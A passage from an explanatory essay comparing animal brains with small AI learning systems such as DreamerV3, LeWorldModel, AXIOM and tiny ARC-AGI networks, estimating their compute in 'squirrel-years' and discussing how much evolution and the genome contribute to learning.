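A chick sees the object and also walks to it. In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023) put 312 simulated agents in the virtual box and let each control its own movements for a million steps. Each agent had a small convolutional network for vision and learned by reinforcement. Chicks receive no reward for approaching the object, so the agents were rewarded only for encountering something new or hard to predict.

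The agents did far worse than the passive networks. All the chicks imprinted, but only 37% of the agents did. When the other screen was blank, the chicks spent an average of 88% of their time beside the familiar object. In the recognition test, 87% of the chicks recognized their object from new angles, compared with 5% of the agents. Another 21% of the agents preferred the unfamiliar object, which was often closer, pixel for pixel, to the picture they had originally seen.

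Better eyesight alone would probably not close this gap, because similar convolutional networks had learned to recognise the object when the task involved only watching. The agents' drives may be part of the explanation. Imprinting makes a chick seek out what it already knows, whereas these agents received rewards for novelty. An engineer could presumably add a reward for familiarity, but a chick hatches with that drive. The agents also varied far more than the chicks, even though every agent started with the same learning rules in the same box.

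Some of what a chick has at hatching may be learned. Before birth, waves of spontaneous activity sweep across an animal's retina and help to organise its visual system. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026), in *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, simulated these waves with settings for chicks and trained small transformers on up to 160,000 images of the waves. The untrained transformers were not particularly sensitive to edges or shapes. After training, their early layers responded to the angle of a line, and their later layers grouped objects by shape instead of colour. Each successive layer also drew on a larger part of the image, as in a newborn animal's visual system.

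Pandey and colleagues conclude that brains and transformers learn in common ways. The evidence doesn't fully support this, since two different learning rules can produce the same arrangement. But the experiment does show that a genome could specify a general learner and a source of practice images instead of all of this wiring. An engineer could copy that approach with little compute.

### An arena built from animal psychology

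Recognising one object covers very little of the five-part yardstick. The Animal-AI Environment, which Matthew Crosby and colleagues developed, tests a wider range of abilities. It is a simulated arena where an agent has to find food, and many of its tasks are versions of animal experiments. The agent may have to go round a barrier, keep track of food that has rolled out of sight, or move an object to reach the food.

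Real crows and squirrels do not play the simulation, but children can, and they have generally done better in it than AI agents.

LLMs that can process images have also done worse than children in the arena, but these were older models, so their results are a poor guide to what the LLMs of 2026 can do.

### Ranking brains and machines by lifetime compute

Jacob Cannell, who argued that brains are close to the limit of energy efficiency, proposed in 2022 to put all brains and AI systems on a single scale. His formula is:

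P = C × T

Cannell claims that the abilities of the best systems are roughly proportional to the total compute they use in a lifetime of learning, as long as the network is large enough for its data and has a good learning method. This total is the number of operations a system performs in one step multiplied by the number of steps it spends learning. A raven has about 2.2 billion neurons. Assuming 1,000 synapses per neuron, 100 operations per synapse per second and about three years (10⁸ seconds) to mature, its total is about 2 × 10²² operations.

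| System | Cannell's estimate of P, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Honeybee | 10¹⁷ |
| AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Cat | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Raven | 2 × 10²² |
| VPT, which plays the video game Minecraft | 5 × 10²² |
| GPT-3, an LLM from 2020 | 3 × 10²³ |
| Human at about 30 | 10²⁵ |

The formula works best for systems that do similar things. It ranks a bee below a cat and a cat below a person, and it ranks AlexNet well below the more capable image-recognition networks that followed it. Cannell also estimates that an image network from 2021 took about as much compute to train as an owl monkey's visual cortex, and he considers their abilities comparable.

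If Cannell is right, matching a raven's abilities would take about 2 × 10²² operations, even for a system without language. That is modest by current standards. One AI chip at full speed could perform that many operations in about eight months, and Grok 4's estimated training compute is 25,000 times greater. Cannell's figure may be too high, because it assumes 100 operations per synapse per second. At Carlsmith's firing rates of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, with one operation per spike, the total would be 100 to 1,000 times lower. Cannell's higher rate makes more sense as an estimate for ordinary chips, which process every connection whether or not a spike arrives.

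The formula's weak point is the abilities that P is supposed to predict. Cannell asks readers to imagine that a committee of experts ranked the systems by intelligence, but no committee did. The order is fairly obvious among animals as different as a roundworm, a bee and a person, but whether a cat ranks above a program that plays Minecraft depends on who is judging.

Shah challenged Cannell's comparison of VPT with a cat. VPT learned by copying 70,000 hours of human play and then practised for rewards until it could make diamond tools, which takes a long series of steps. Cannell first wrote that it played as well as expert humans, but withdrew this after Shah objected. He still thought VPT was more capable than a cat in the ways that matter for general intelligence. He argued that no cat could learn to make diamond tools, even with its brain wired to the game, while VPT's method could probably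 learn to play a realistic game about being a cat. Shah rated VPT well below a cat. He was not sure that it was particularly good at planning or using tools, rather than memorising the strategies people use most often. He also noted that most simulations are far less varied than the real world. Nobody has built the cat game, so neither of them could point to a result.

### One task or a whole animal

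As a rough calculation, suppose Shor's image network ran ten times a second. It would use 2 × 10⁸ FLOP/s, and the middle estimate for a whole bee brain is about 65 times that. If the bee's brain continuously does 65 jobs as demanding as this one, the network has no advantage in computation. The number of jobs is hard to estimate. A bee has to stay in the air, avoid obstacles, find its way home, recognise flowers, handle them and remember which ones were worth visiting. Some of these may need less computation than sorting pictures, and several may share the same early stages of vision.

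A reader of Shor's comparison suggested that a better test would be how much of a bee's behaviour engineers could reproduce by joining many separate networks into one virtual bee. The total compute would then include every task the virtual bee could do, plus the compute needed to decide from moment to moment which task to do next, which single-task comparisons don't measure.

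## Small systems that learn without language

Nobody has built the virtual bee, but several small systems can predict the result of an action, plan a sequence of moves or steer a vehicle. None of the systems in this section learns from text, and several train on a single graphics card.

### DreamerV3 and the Minecraft diamond

DreamerV3 is a reinforcement learning program from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues ran it on more than 150 tasks, including Atari games and simulated robots, without adjusting its settings for each kind of task (*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, 2023; published in *Nature* in 2025). The hardest task was to find a diamond in the video game Minecraft, starting with no tools.

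The program has three neural networks. A world model compresses each picture into a short code and predicts the code and reward that will follow an action. A critic estimates how much reward lies ahead, and an actor chooses what to do. They learn together in a loop:

1. The actor plays the game, and the program stores the pictures, actions and rewards.
2. The world model trains on stretches of this record. It has to rebuild each picture from its code and predict the next code and the reward.
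3. Starting from stored moments, the world model and the actor continue for 15 imaginary steps without using the game.
4. The critic learns to predict the rewards on these imaginary stretches. The actor becomes more likely to repeat actions that turned out better than the critic had estimated.

Fifteen steps are only 0.75 seconds of Minecraft, while an experienced player needs about 20 minutes to get a diamond. The critic bridges the gap. Leaving aside an averaging step, it adjusts its estimate towards this target:

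target = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ¹⁴r₁₅ + γ¹⁵V

The r terms are the imagined rewards, V is the critic's own estimate for the situation at the end of the stretch, and γ is 0.997, so later rewards count slightly less. Value can therefore pass back from the diamond to the iron pickaxe that digs it out, and from the pickaxe to the iron, much as it passed from food to bottle cap in Lind's simulated ravens. Unlike those ravens, DreamerV3 has to work out what is in front of it from a picture of 64 by 64 pixels. (It also gets a list of what it is carrying, and its health and hunger.)

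The agent earned one point for each of 12 items on the way to the diamond, starting with a log. Every attempt took place in a new, randomly generated world and ended when the player died or after 30 minutes. Hafner and colleagues made the controls easier than a human player's by simplifying block-breaking and providing ready-made commands for crafting.

All ten training runs found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, and none of the three rival algorithms found any. Each run used a model with 200 million parameters and took 8.9 days on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics card. VPT, which started by copying human play, needed 720 graphics cards for nine days.

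Even at the end of training, DreamerV3 got a diamond in only 0.4% of attempts. Training took 100 million steps, which the paper equates with about 100 days of play, but at its stated rate of 20 steps per second they come to 58 days. A successor, Dreamer 4, learned from recordings of paid players and then practised in its own world model. It made an iron pickaxe in 29% of attempts and got a diamond in 0.7%, according to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025).

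### From graphics-card days to squirrel-years

DreamerV3's training time can be converted into FLOP and compared with the work of a squirrel's brain:

1. 8.9 days are about 769,000 seconds.
2. An A100 can perform at most 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, so the training took at most 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP.
3. On the middle estimate, a squirrel's brain performs about 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP per year. The training therefore took at most 1.7 squirrel-years.

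The answer is six days with the high estimate for the squirrel and 170 years with the low one. Even the maximum of 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP is about one two-millionth of the estimate for Grok 4.

The graphics card probably did much less arithmetic than its maximum. DreamerV3 trained on each stored step about 32 times, for a total of 3.2 billion training steps. If each training step takes six FLOP per parameter, and each of the 15 imagined steps that follow takes two per parameter, the total is about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or two months of computation by a squirrel's brain. This is an underestimate because the networks that process pictures use the same parameters many times per picture.

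DreamerV3 therefore used between 5 × 10¹² and 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per second of play, one to ten times the middle estimate for a squirrel's brain. The squirrels that corrected their landings within five jumps had years of earlier practice, but no obvious advantage in computation per second of experience.

A squirrel's brain uses far less energy. An A100 draws up to 400 watts, so running one for 8.9 days uses up to 85 kilowatt-hours, which a squirrel's brain would take about 80 years to use. That figure doesn't include the computers that ran 64 copies of the game.

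Extra computation can also replace some experience. When Hafner and colleagues compared models with 12 million to 400 million parameters on two other tasks, the larger ones scored higher and needed less practice. Training more often on the same stored experience had a similar effect. A machine that learns in few trials, as a crow does, may therefore need more compute.

Running the trained system takes little compute because the actor picks each action without first simulating the future. At two FLOP per parameter and 20 steps per second, the system needs roughly 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, less than the low estimate for a squirrel.

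### LeWorldModel plans before it moves

LeWorldModel predicts the results of possible actions while it acts, an approach proposed by LeCun, one of the researchers behind it. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026, *LeWorldModel*) trained it on recordings of pictures and actions, without rewards. It has about 15 million parameters and learns each task in a few hours on one graphics card.

A network called the encoder turns each picture into a list of 192 numbers. A second network, the predictor, takes recent lists and an action and predicts the next list. Unlike DreamerV3, the system never has to rebuild the picture, so it can ignore details that don't help it predict.

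This design has an obvious loophole. If the encoder gave every picture the same list, every prediction would be perfect and the system would have learned nothing. Maes and colleagues close the loophole with a second term in the quantity that training reduces:

loss = ‖predicted list − actual list‖² + 0.1 × R

R measures how far the lists for many pictures are from a bell-shaped spread. The program checks this along 1,024 random directions. Identical lists make R large, so the encoder has to give different situations different lists.

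To act, LeWorldModel needs a picture of the goal. Its main test, Push-T, is a flat simulated world in which a dot has to push a T-shaped block into position. The system plans in four steps:

1. It draws 300 random sequences of actions.
2. The predictor works out where each one would lead.
3. The program keeps the 30 sequences whose final lists are closest to the goal's, and draws 300 new ones similar to them.
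4. After up to 30 rounds it carries out the best plan, looks again and makes a new one.

Each plan takes five predictions and covers 25 time steps of the simulation. One round of planning can require 45,000 predictions, or roughly 10¹² FLOP for a predictor with 10 million parameters. By the middle estimate, a squirrel's brain does that much computation in about a quarter of a second. Planning took just under a second on the graphics card, 48 times faster than with DINO-WM, a rival system that relies on a large image network trained on about 124 million pictures.

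LeWorldModel succeeded in 96% of the Push-T tests, compared with 92% for DINO-WM and 78% for PLDM, whose method is more like LeWorldModel's. Its lead over DINO-WM amounts to about two of the 50 test cases. All the goals were within 25 time steps of the start, as far as one plan reaches. Maes and colleagues say that planning is still limited to short horizons.

It did slightly worse than DINO-WM at moving a cube with a simulated robot arm, and worse than both rivals on the easiest task, moving a dot through a door between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suspect that such a simple world has too little variety to fill the bell-shaped spread. In the cube task, the lists contained almost no usable information about which way the cube was turned. A machine would need that kind of information to fit one stick into another.

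Training took very little compute. Three hours at the full speed of the card used, an Nvidia L40S, would be about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or ten days of a squirrel's brain activity on the middle estimate. But the system learned Push-T from 20,000 recordings of expert play, while the crows that joined two sticks had no demonstrations. The system also used a separate model for each task.

### AXIOM and its efficiency claims

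*AXIOM* (Heins and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent of the same name that learns simple video games within 10,000 steps. It needs much less experience because its designers built in the assumption that the world consists of objects. Most of the work took place at VERSES, a Canadian company that hopes to sell the technology.

AXIOM uses no neural networks. It sorts what it sees into groups, and does so at four levels:

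- It groups pixels by colour and position into objects.
- It groups objects by colour and shape into types, so that what it learns about one ball applies to other balls of the same type.
- It builds a collection of simple movements, such as falling or sliding. Each has the form x′ = Dx + b, where x describes an object now, x′ describes it one step later, and D and b are learned numbers.
- It learns which movement and reward to expect, given the player's action and the nearest other object.

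AXIOM starts a new group when no existing group fits an observation well. Every 500 frames, it tries to merge groups that make similar predictions. Suppose the player loses a point when a ball hits the floor on the left, and again when one hits it on the right. Merging the two events gives a rule for the whole floor, including places where no ball has landed yet. AXIOM chooses actions by simulating many possible futures and favoring those that would bring reward or new information.

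Heins and colleagues tested AXIOM on ten games they had made for the purpose, with plain single-coloured shapes. They compared it with DreamerV3 and with BBF, a program that has no world model and is known for learning from little experience. Their table of results shows that AXIOM came last in two games, Cross and Drive, although they write that it did at least as well as both programs in every game. It was far ahead in four games, including Hunt, where it collected 206 points on average, while DreamerV3 got 6 and BBF got 4. The other four games were ties or had leads that were small compared with the variation between runs.

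The comparison of cost is also less one-sided than it first appears. These are the paper's measurements on an A100 card:

| | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.3 to 1.6 million | 6.5 million | 420 million |
| Learning, per step | 18 ms | 135 ms | 221 ms |
| Planning, per step | 252 to 534 ms | none | 823 ms |
| Total for 10,000 steps | 45 to 92 minutes | 23 minutes | 2.9 hours |

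AXIOM updates its model quickly but plans slowly, so BBF completes the same number of steps two to four times faster. The figure of 420 million parameters also reflects a choice of model size. Hafner's default model had 200 million, and a version with 12 million did equally well on some robot-control tasks.

In a press release, VERSES (2025) announced that AXIOM was "97% more efficient" than DreamerV3 and learned 39 times faster. These are the same result, since using a 39th of the computing time saves 97% of it. In a table from VERSES, AXIOM became competent after 0.16 hours of computing time and DreamerV3 after 6.23 hours. DreamerV3 needed between seven and eight times as many steps of play (24,207 against 3,175). AXIOM's time works out to 0.18 seconds per step, which is faster than any speed in the research paper. At the paper's speeds, AXIOM would need 13 to 26 times less computing time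 than DreamerV3.

That is still a large reduction, and an outside firm partly confirmed it. In a report hosted by VERSES, Soothsayer Analytics (2025) found that AXIOM often took less than half as long per step as DreamerV3.

AXIOM's strongest point is how little experience it needed. Heins and colleagues also changed the objects halfway through a game. AXIOM coped with new shapes, but when the colours changed, it treated the objects as new types and had to relearn how they moved. By contrast, the squirrels given a lever box of a different shape and colour immediately used effective actions again.

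AXIOM's knowledge of objects came from its engineers, and Heins and colleagues call this a limitation. They had not yet applied the method to Atari games or Minecraft, where the pictures are harder to divide into objects.

### Tiny networks and coloured grids

ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles that François Chollet introduced in 2019 to test whether a machine can work out a new rule from a few examples. Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule, such as filling in each closed shape, turns the first grid in every pair into the second. The solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, is a harder set.

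Two small networks did surprisingly well on these puzzles. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Guan Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents HRM, a network with 27 million parameters that trained on about 1,000 examples. One part of it updates quickly and another slowly, an arrangement inspired by the brain. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) replaces both parts with a single two-layer network of 7 million parameters, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which scored higher.

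TRM starts with a rough answer and improves it. Its working memory consists of the question x, the current answer y and a set of scratch notes z. In outline, one improvement step looks like this:

1. z ← f(x, y, z), repeated n times
2. y ← f(y, z)

The same small network f does both jobs. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report from the organisation that runs the ARC competition, explains that TRM takes up to 16 such steps, so it can correct its earlier answers. Reusing one network allows a long calculation without many parameters.

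| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 20 to 34% | 4% |
| TRM | 7 million | 45% | 8% |
| HRM, in ARC Prize's test | 27 million | 32% | 2% |
| OpenAI's o3 (medium), an LLM, May 2025 | not public | 53% | 3% |
| Average person | – | 77% | about 75% |

The human figures come from *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), and people did not all take the same puzzles as the machines. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the set, says scores below 5% are mostly noise, so TRM's 8% is the only meaningful machine score in the last column. It beat most LLMs in 2025, but LLMs have since scored far higher. OpenAI reported 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

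ARC Prize tested HRM on hidden puzzles, where it scored 32%, down from the 41% that Wang and colleagues had reported. To find the source of HRM's ability, ARC Prize then removed or replaced parts of the system. Its paper *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that an ordinary transformer of similar size did almost as well, so the brain-inspired division into fast and slow parts made little difference. Repeatedly refining the answer mattered much more, especially during training.

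ARC Prize also found that most of HRM's performance came from memorising solutions to the particular tasks in the test. These networks train on the same kind of puzzle they are tested on. Before HRM answers a test puzzle, it has trained on that puzzle's example pairs in hundreds of altered versions, with the grids rotated or the colours swapped. Practice on other puzzles helped only a little. HRM therefore needs a round of training before it can solve a new puzzle, while a person might see the rule just by looking.

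CompressARC takes this to its limit by starting with an untrained network for every puzzle and using no other data. It searches for the most compact description of the examples, on the principle that a simple rule that fits them will probably also give the missing answer. It took third place in ARC Prize's 2025 paper awards, which TRM won. CompressARC solves a fifth of the puzzles, which is good evidence that a machine can learn from very few examples without a large model, although its designers had to build useful assumptions about grids into the network.

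A model with few parameters can still need a lot of computation, as *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) points out. If TRM updates its notes six times in each improvement step, it runs the network seven times per step and 112 times in 16 steps. On a grid of 900 cells, the largest size, that takes about 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP. These systems also solve many altered versions of each puzzle and take a vote among the answers. With 100 versions, the total is 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, as much as a squirrel's brain does in half a minute on the middle estimate. A gaming graphics card could do this in a few seconds.

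### Nineteen neurons and a camera

*Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (Mathias Lechner, Ramin Hasani and colleagues, 2020) describes a 19-neuron controller that kept a real car in its lane. It is the smallest controller that people cite in this debate. Its design copies the general layout of circuits in the worm *C. elegans*, in which signals pass from sensory neurons through intermediate and command neurons to motor neurons.

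The researchers recorded hours of people driving around Boston and trained the network to steer as the drivers did. Each artificial neuron changes its state at a speed that depends on its inputs, which lets a small number of neurons keep track of how the scene is changing.

The 19 neurons handled only the last stage of the calculation. Before that, a convolutional network reduced the camera picture to a few features, such as the edges of the road. The two parts were trained together. The whole system had about 75,000 adjustable parameters, nearly all of them in the convolutional network. That is still tiny, and a cheap processor could run it.

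The car's abilities were narrow, like the Delft drone's. The network set only the steering angle, so it did not choose a route or deal with traffic.

### The systems against the yardstick

| System | Few trials | New objects | Several steps | Long retention | Control of a body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | No, 58 days of play for Minecraft | Partly, new worlds made of familiar things | Yes, up to 12 items, but rarely the last | Not tested | Simulated only |
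| LeWorldModel | No, 20,000 recordings for Push-T | Not shown | Short pushes only | Not tested | Simulated only |
| AXIOM | Partly, 10,000 steps of play | New shapes yes, new colours only after relearning | Little, as the games avoid long chains | Not tested | A shape on a screen |
| HRM and TRM | A few examples, but many rounds of training on them | New puzzles, after training on their examples | No actions | Not tested | None |
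| 19-neuron network | No, hours of driving | Not shown | No | Not tested | Yes, the steering of a real car |

No system passes more than one part outright, and their strengths are hard to combine. AXIOM learns quickly because its world is simple, while DreamerV3 handles a complicated world by practising for weeks. The same DreamerV3 learning program works on a wide range of tasks, but it trains a new network for each one, so the network trained to find diamonds cannot play Atari.

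By this measure, these systems are not limited by computation. DreamerV3's training took at most a couple of squirrel-years on the middle estimate, and the other systems with known training times took far less. Their designers could have used thousands of times more computation and still used less than an LLM does. It is unclear whether the extra computation would produce the missing abilities, and Dreamer 4's 0.7% success rate suggests that it might not do so quickly.

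The squirrels that remembered the lever box after 22 months had kept learning other things in the meantime. A saved file of parameters does not fade, but a neural network often overwrites what it knew about an old task when it learns a new one. AXIOM might avoid some of this because it can add new groups and leave the old ones alone. Heins and colleagues tested each game separately, so they did not find out whether AXIOM could learn a second game and still play the first.

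## How much of the learning evolution had already done

A squirrel that corrects its landing within five jumps inherited a genome shaped by hundreds of millions of years of natural selection on nervous systems, whereas DreamerV3 started with random parameters. This inheritance is the main objection to comparing an animal's lifetime with the training of an LLM. If the squirrel's training includes everything that went into producing its genome, it could have taken far more compute than any LLM's.

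Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York State, argues in The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks* that animals can learn from less data than AI models because they inherit solutions from evolution. A model such as GPT-4 learned from what may be dozens of terabytes of text, many orders of magnitude more data than a squirrel needs to learn to find its way by sight. Zador is surely right that animals inherit a great deal, but all of it has to fit in a small genome.

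### Behaviour without a teacher

In the mid-20th century the Austrian zoologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt raised red squirrels in isolation, fed them liquid food and gave them nothing to dig in. When he later offered them nuts, they ate some and tried to bury others. They scratched at the solid floor, pushed each nut down with their snouts and made the motions of covering it, although there was no soil. They can't have learned this from other squirrels, or from succeeding at it, since the nuts stayed in plain view.

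A squirrel that inherits the movements for hiding food still has to learn where it put each nut, because no genome could contain those locations. Young rats similarly inherit the tendency to map space but have to learn what goes on the map. According to *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024), a rat's brain begins to form this map the first time the animal explores outside the nest.

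### Running a fly's wiring diagram

The fruit fly offers a more direct test of how much behaviour comes from wiring, because researchers have mapped nearly every connection in its brain. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) used such a map, called a connectome, to simulate 127,400 neurons and about 50 million synapses. They did not train the simulation.

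Every simulated neuron follows the same rules. Its voltage v rests at −52 millivolts, and it fires when v reaches −45. Incoming spikes add to a quantity g, which pushes the voltage up or down and fades within several milliseconds:

- change in v per millisecond = [g − (v + 52)] / 20
- when a connected neuron fires, g changes by 0.275 × the number of synapses between the two

The change is positive if the sending neuron excites its targets and negative if it inhibits them. Shiu and colleagues chose only the 0.275 millivolt value and took the other settings from earlier work.

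When they activated the simulated neurons that taste sugar, the signal spread to a motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis, the tube it eats with. This happened in every run with the real wiring but in only one of 100 runs with the connection strengths shuffled. They then used the model to predict which of 106 types of neuron would make a living fly lift its proboscis, and tested each type by switching it on with light. Ten of the 11 types predicted to make the fly lift its proboscis did so, as did four of the other 95.

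Across all the experiments, 91% of 164 predictions were right. This slightly overstates the model's accuracy, because most of the 106 types do nothing, so "no" was usually the correct prediction for them. Excluding those 106 types, accuracy was 84%. The model did badly with neurons that act by inhibition, because its neurons are silent until excited and so have no activity to inhibit. It also leaves out hormones, hunger and learning.

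Others have since given the simulated brain a body. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks to food, cleans itself and eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that separate programs, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs, and that the team set many of the links between brain and body by hand, though some reports described the result as an uploaded fly. Two weeks later, other researchers showed that a network based on a worm's connectome could also control a simulated fly's body, as The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* reports. If a network with a worm's wiring can be trained to control a fly's body, a trained model's success is little evidence of what the wiring contributed.

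In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by not training anything. They used a newer map of 172,433 neurons, which includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Two fixed rules connect the network to a simulated body. Smells and approaching objects set the firing of sensory neurons, and the firing of leg motor neurons sets the gait. They then placed 20 simulated flies in nine arenas with 32 odour sources, many behind walls.

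| Version | Share of odour sources reached |
|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 95% |
| Same number of connections per neuron, but to different partners | 18% |
| Random walk at the same speed | 7% |
| Leg commands replayed with the senses off | 2% |

The network could also learn to avoid an odour it had previously approached, if certain synapses were weakened whenever a dopamine signal arrived. But in the unadjusted network, any odour activated 68% of the cells that store odour memories, compared with 5 to 10% in a real fly. Minnick and colleagues had to reduce one class of synapse to 15% of its strength before the simulated fly could link the dopamine signal to a particular odour. Only seven of 15 well-known pathways passed their tests, and stronger signals to the legs on one side turned the simulated fly the wrong way.

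These maps come from adult flies, so they could include some effects of experience, though probably not many, since one fly's wiring closely resembles another's. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, contrasts flies, whose wiring largely determines what their brains do, with mammals, whose cortex depends much more on learning. A squirrel may therefore inherit a smaller share of its abilities than a fly does.

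### A genome is too small for a wiring list

DNA has four kinds of base, so each base can carry two bits of information. The human genome has about 3.2 billion base pairs, according to *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024), so it can carry about 6.4 billion bits, or 0.8 gigabytes. Other mammals have genomes of similar length. Bird genomes usually have a little over a billion base pairs, or about 0.3 gigabytes.

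To list a brain's wiring, you would have to name the neuron at the receiving end of each connection. Picking out one of a squirrel's 450 million neurons takes 29 bits. With 1,000 synapses per neuron, the whole list comes to 4.5 × 10¹¹ × 29 bits, or about 1.6 terabytes. The same calculation for other animals gives:

| Animal | Genome | Wiring list | Does the list fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 25 megabytes | 11 kilobytes | Yes, 2,000 times over |
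| Fruit fly | about 45 megabytes | 26 megabytes | Barely |
| Grey squirrel | about 0.8 gigabytes | 1.6 terabytes | No, 2,000 times too long |
| Crow | about 0.3 gigabytes | 5.8 terabytes | No, 19,000 times too long |

The lists for the squirrel and crow would be ten times longer if each neuron had 10,000 synapses. They also leave out the strength of each synapse, and the genome has to build the rest of the animal as well. A fly's genome could in principle specify every connection in its brain, but a crow's genome is far too small to do so.

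A crow's genome is too small to hold anything like the trained parameters of a large network, so the crow cannot have inherited them. At one byte per parameter, Amazon's Ergo takes up about 3,700 times as much space as the crow's whole genome. This limits how much of the crow's learning can be credited to evolution.

### Squeezing a network through a small genome

Zador calls this mismatch the "genomic bottleneck". Since the genome cannot list the connections, it must contain compact rules for making them. A rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" takes one line and can wire a network of any size, but it won't produce a spider that can spin a web. Zador, Shuvaev and colleagues asked whether equally compact rules could produce a network that is good at a particular task before any learning.

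They used a small network as the genome and a large one as the brain. Each neuron in the large network has a label made of ones and zeros, loosely like the molecular tags on a real cell. The small network receives the labels of two neurons and returns the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair builds the whole brain. The goal was to minimise

J = E₀ + γH

E₀ is the brain's error rate before any training, H is the size of the genome, and γ sets how heavily size counts. In practice they fixed the genome's size and reduced the error in a loop:

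1. Train the large network briefly on the task.
2. Adjust the small network so that its output comes closer to the large network's connection strengths.
3. Discard the large network, build a new one from the small network's output, and repeat.

| Task | Compression | Score before any training | Score of an ordinary trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
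| Handwritten digits | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs in ten categories | 92 times | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would score 10% on both tasks. The method did even better on the video game BeamRider, where a network compressed about 3,500 times played almost perfectly from the start. That is more compression than the squirrel's wiring list would need, though a squirrel has to do far more than play one game. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports that compression also preserved performance in networks with feedback loops.

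Compression sometimes improved what the network had learned. A network trained in the usual way often made a simulated cheetah move by tumbling or sliding on its back. The compressed version, only 4.9 times smaller, made the cheetah run normally on the first attempt and adapted faster when Shuvaev and colleagues raised gravity by half. The small genome may have had no room to encode the odd ways of moving.

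But the compressed networks did not learn faster. On the photographs, they started with a higher score and then improved at the same rate as a network starting from random values. A genome trained on digits did not help with pictures of clothes and slightly slowed learning. So the experiment shows how a zebra might be born able to walk, but not why a squirrel needs only a few attempts to correct a jump. Shuvaev and colleagues suggest that the genome could also encode the learning rule, which might help, but they did not test this.

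### Is reading the internet a substitute for evolution?

Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI and later led AI at Tesla, argues against Sutton in his October 2025 essay *Animals vs Ghosts*. He points out that a newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes, which it could not do if it had to start by twitching its muscles at random. He concludes that DNA supplies a "powerful initialization" and that much of what looks like learning in animals is maturation or fine adjustment of something already there.

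Developers cannot rerun evolution, so Karpathy treats pretraining, the phase in which an LLM learns to predict text from the internet, as "our crappy evolution". In an interview quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, he said that imitating people's writing produces "ghosts or spirits", a different kind of intelligence from an animal's.

If Karpathy is right, we should compare an LLM's pretraining with the evolution of crows, and whatever the LLM learns after pretraining with a crow's lifetime. Comparing pretraining with a crow's lifetime would be misleading.

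Patel, who interviewed both Karpathy and Sutton, objected that the two processes produce different things. In Zvi's summary, *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Patel argued that evolution had to compress its results into a few gigabytes of DNA, so it is closer to finding a method of learning than to acquiring knowledge. Karpathy agreed that DNA includes learning algorithms, but said he was trying to build useful things, not animals. The sizes support Patel, since a model with a terabyte of parameters can store an enormous number of facts, while a third of a gigabyte of DNA has room for little more than wiring rules, drives and ways of learning.

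Steven Byrnes takes Patel's side of the argument much further. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he describes the human cortex as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that begins in a random state. It consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, and the same design learns vision, language and motor control. People with that design went on to invent farming, computers and rockets, none of which had helped their ancestors survive on the savannah. Evolution cannot have supplied specific knowledge of rockets, so Byrnes concludes that it supplied a powerful general learner, simple enough to fit in the genome. He expects that a small group could eventually write such a learner themselves. (In other essays he assigns inborn drives and reflexes, such as the squirrel's burying, to the brainstem and hypothalamus.)

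The genome arithmetic makes this possible but not easy. A mammal's genome holds 0.8 gigabytes, which is tiny compared with its brain but would fill more than a thousand novels as plain text. Much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain, and the part that matters for learning could be very short, but nobody knows which part that is. Even a short algorithm can be hard to find. Byrnes himself says that dozens of theories about the cortex's layers contradict one another, and that decades of work have not produced the algorithm. His low estimates of the remaining effort apply only once a brain-like system is already doing something impressive, and he thinks most of the work comes before that point.

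The disagreement matters for how much compute training would take. If a crow mostly inherits knowledge, pretraining on video or text could replace that knowledge, though this would take a lot of compute. If it mostly inherits a way of learning, more pretraining with today's methods might never replace that, but a program with the right method could need little compute to train. Experiments such as the one that trained networks on simulated activity in an unborn chick's retina suggest that a general learner can acquire at least some apparently inborn structure by itself.

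### The price of a blind search

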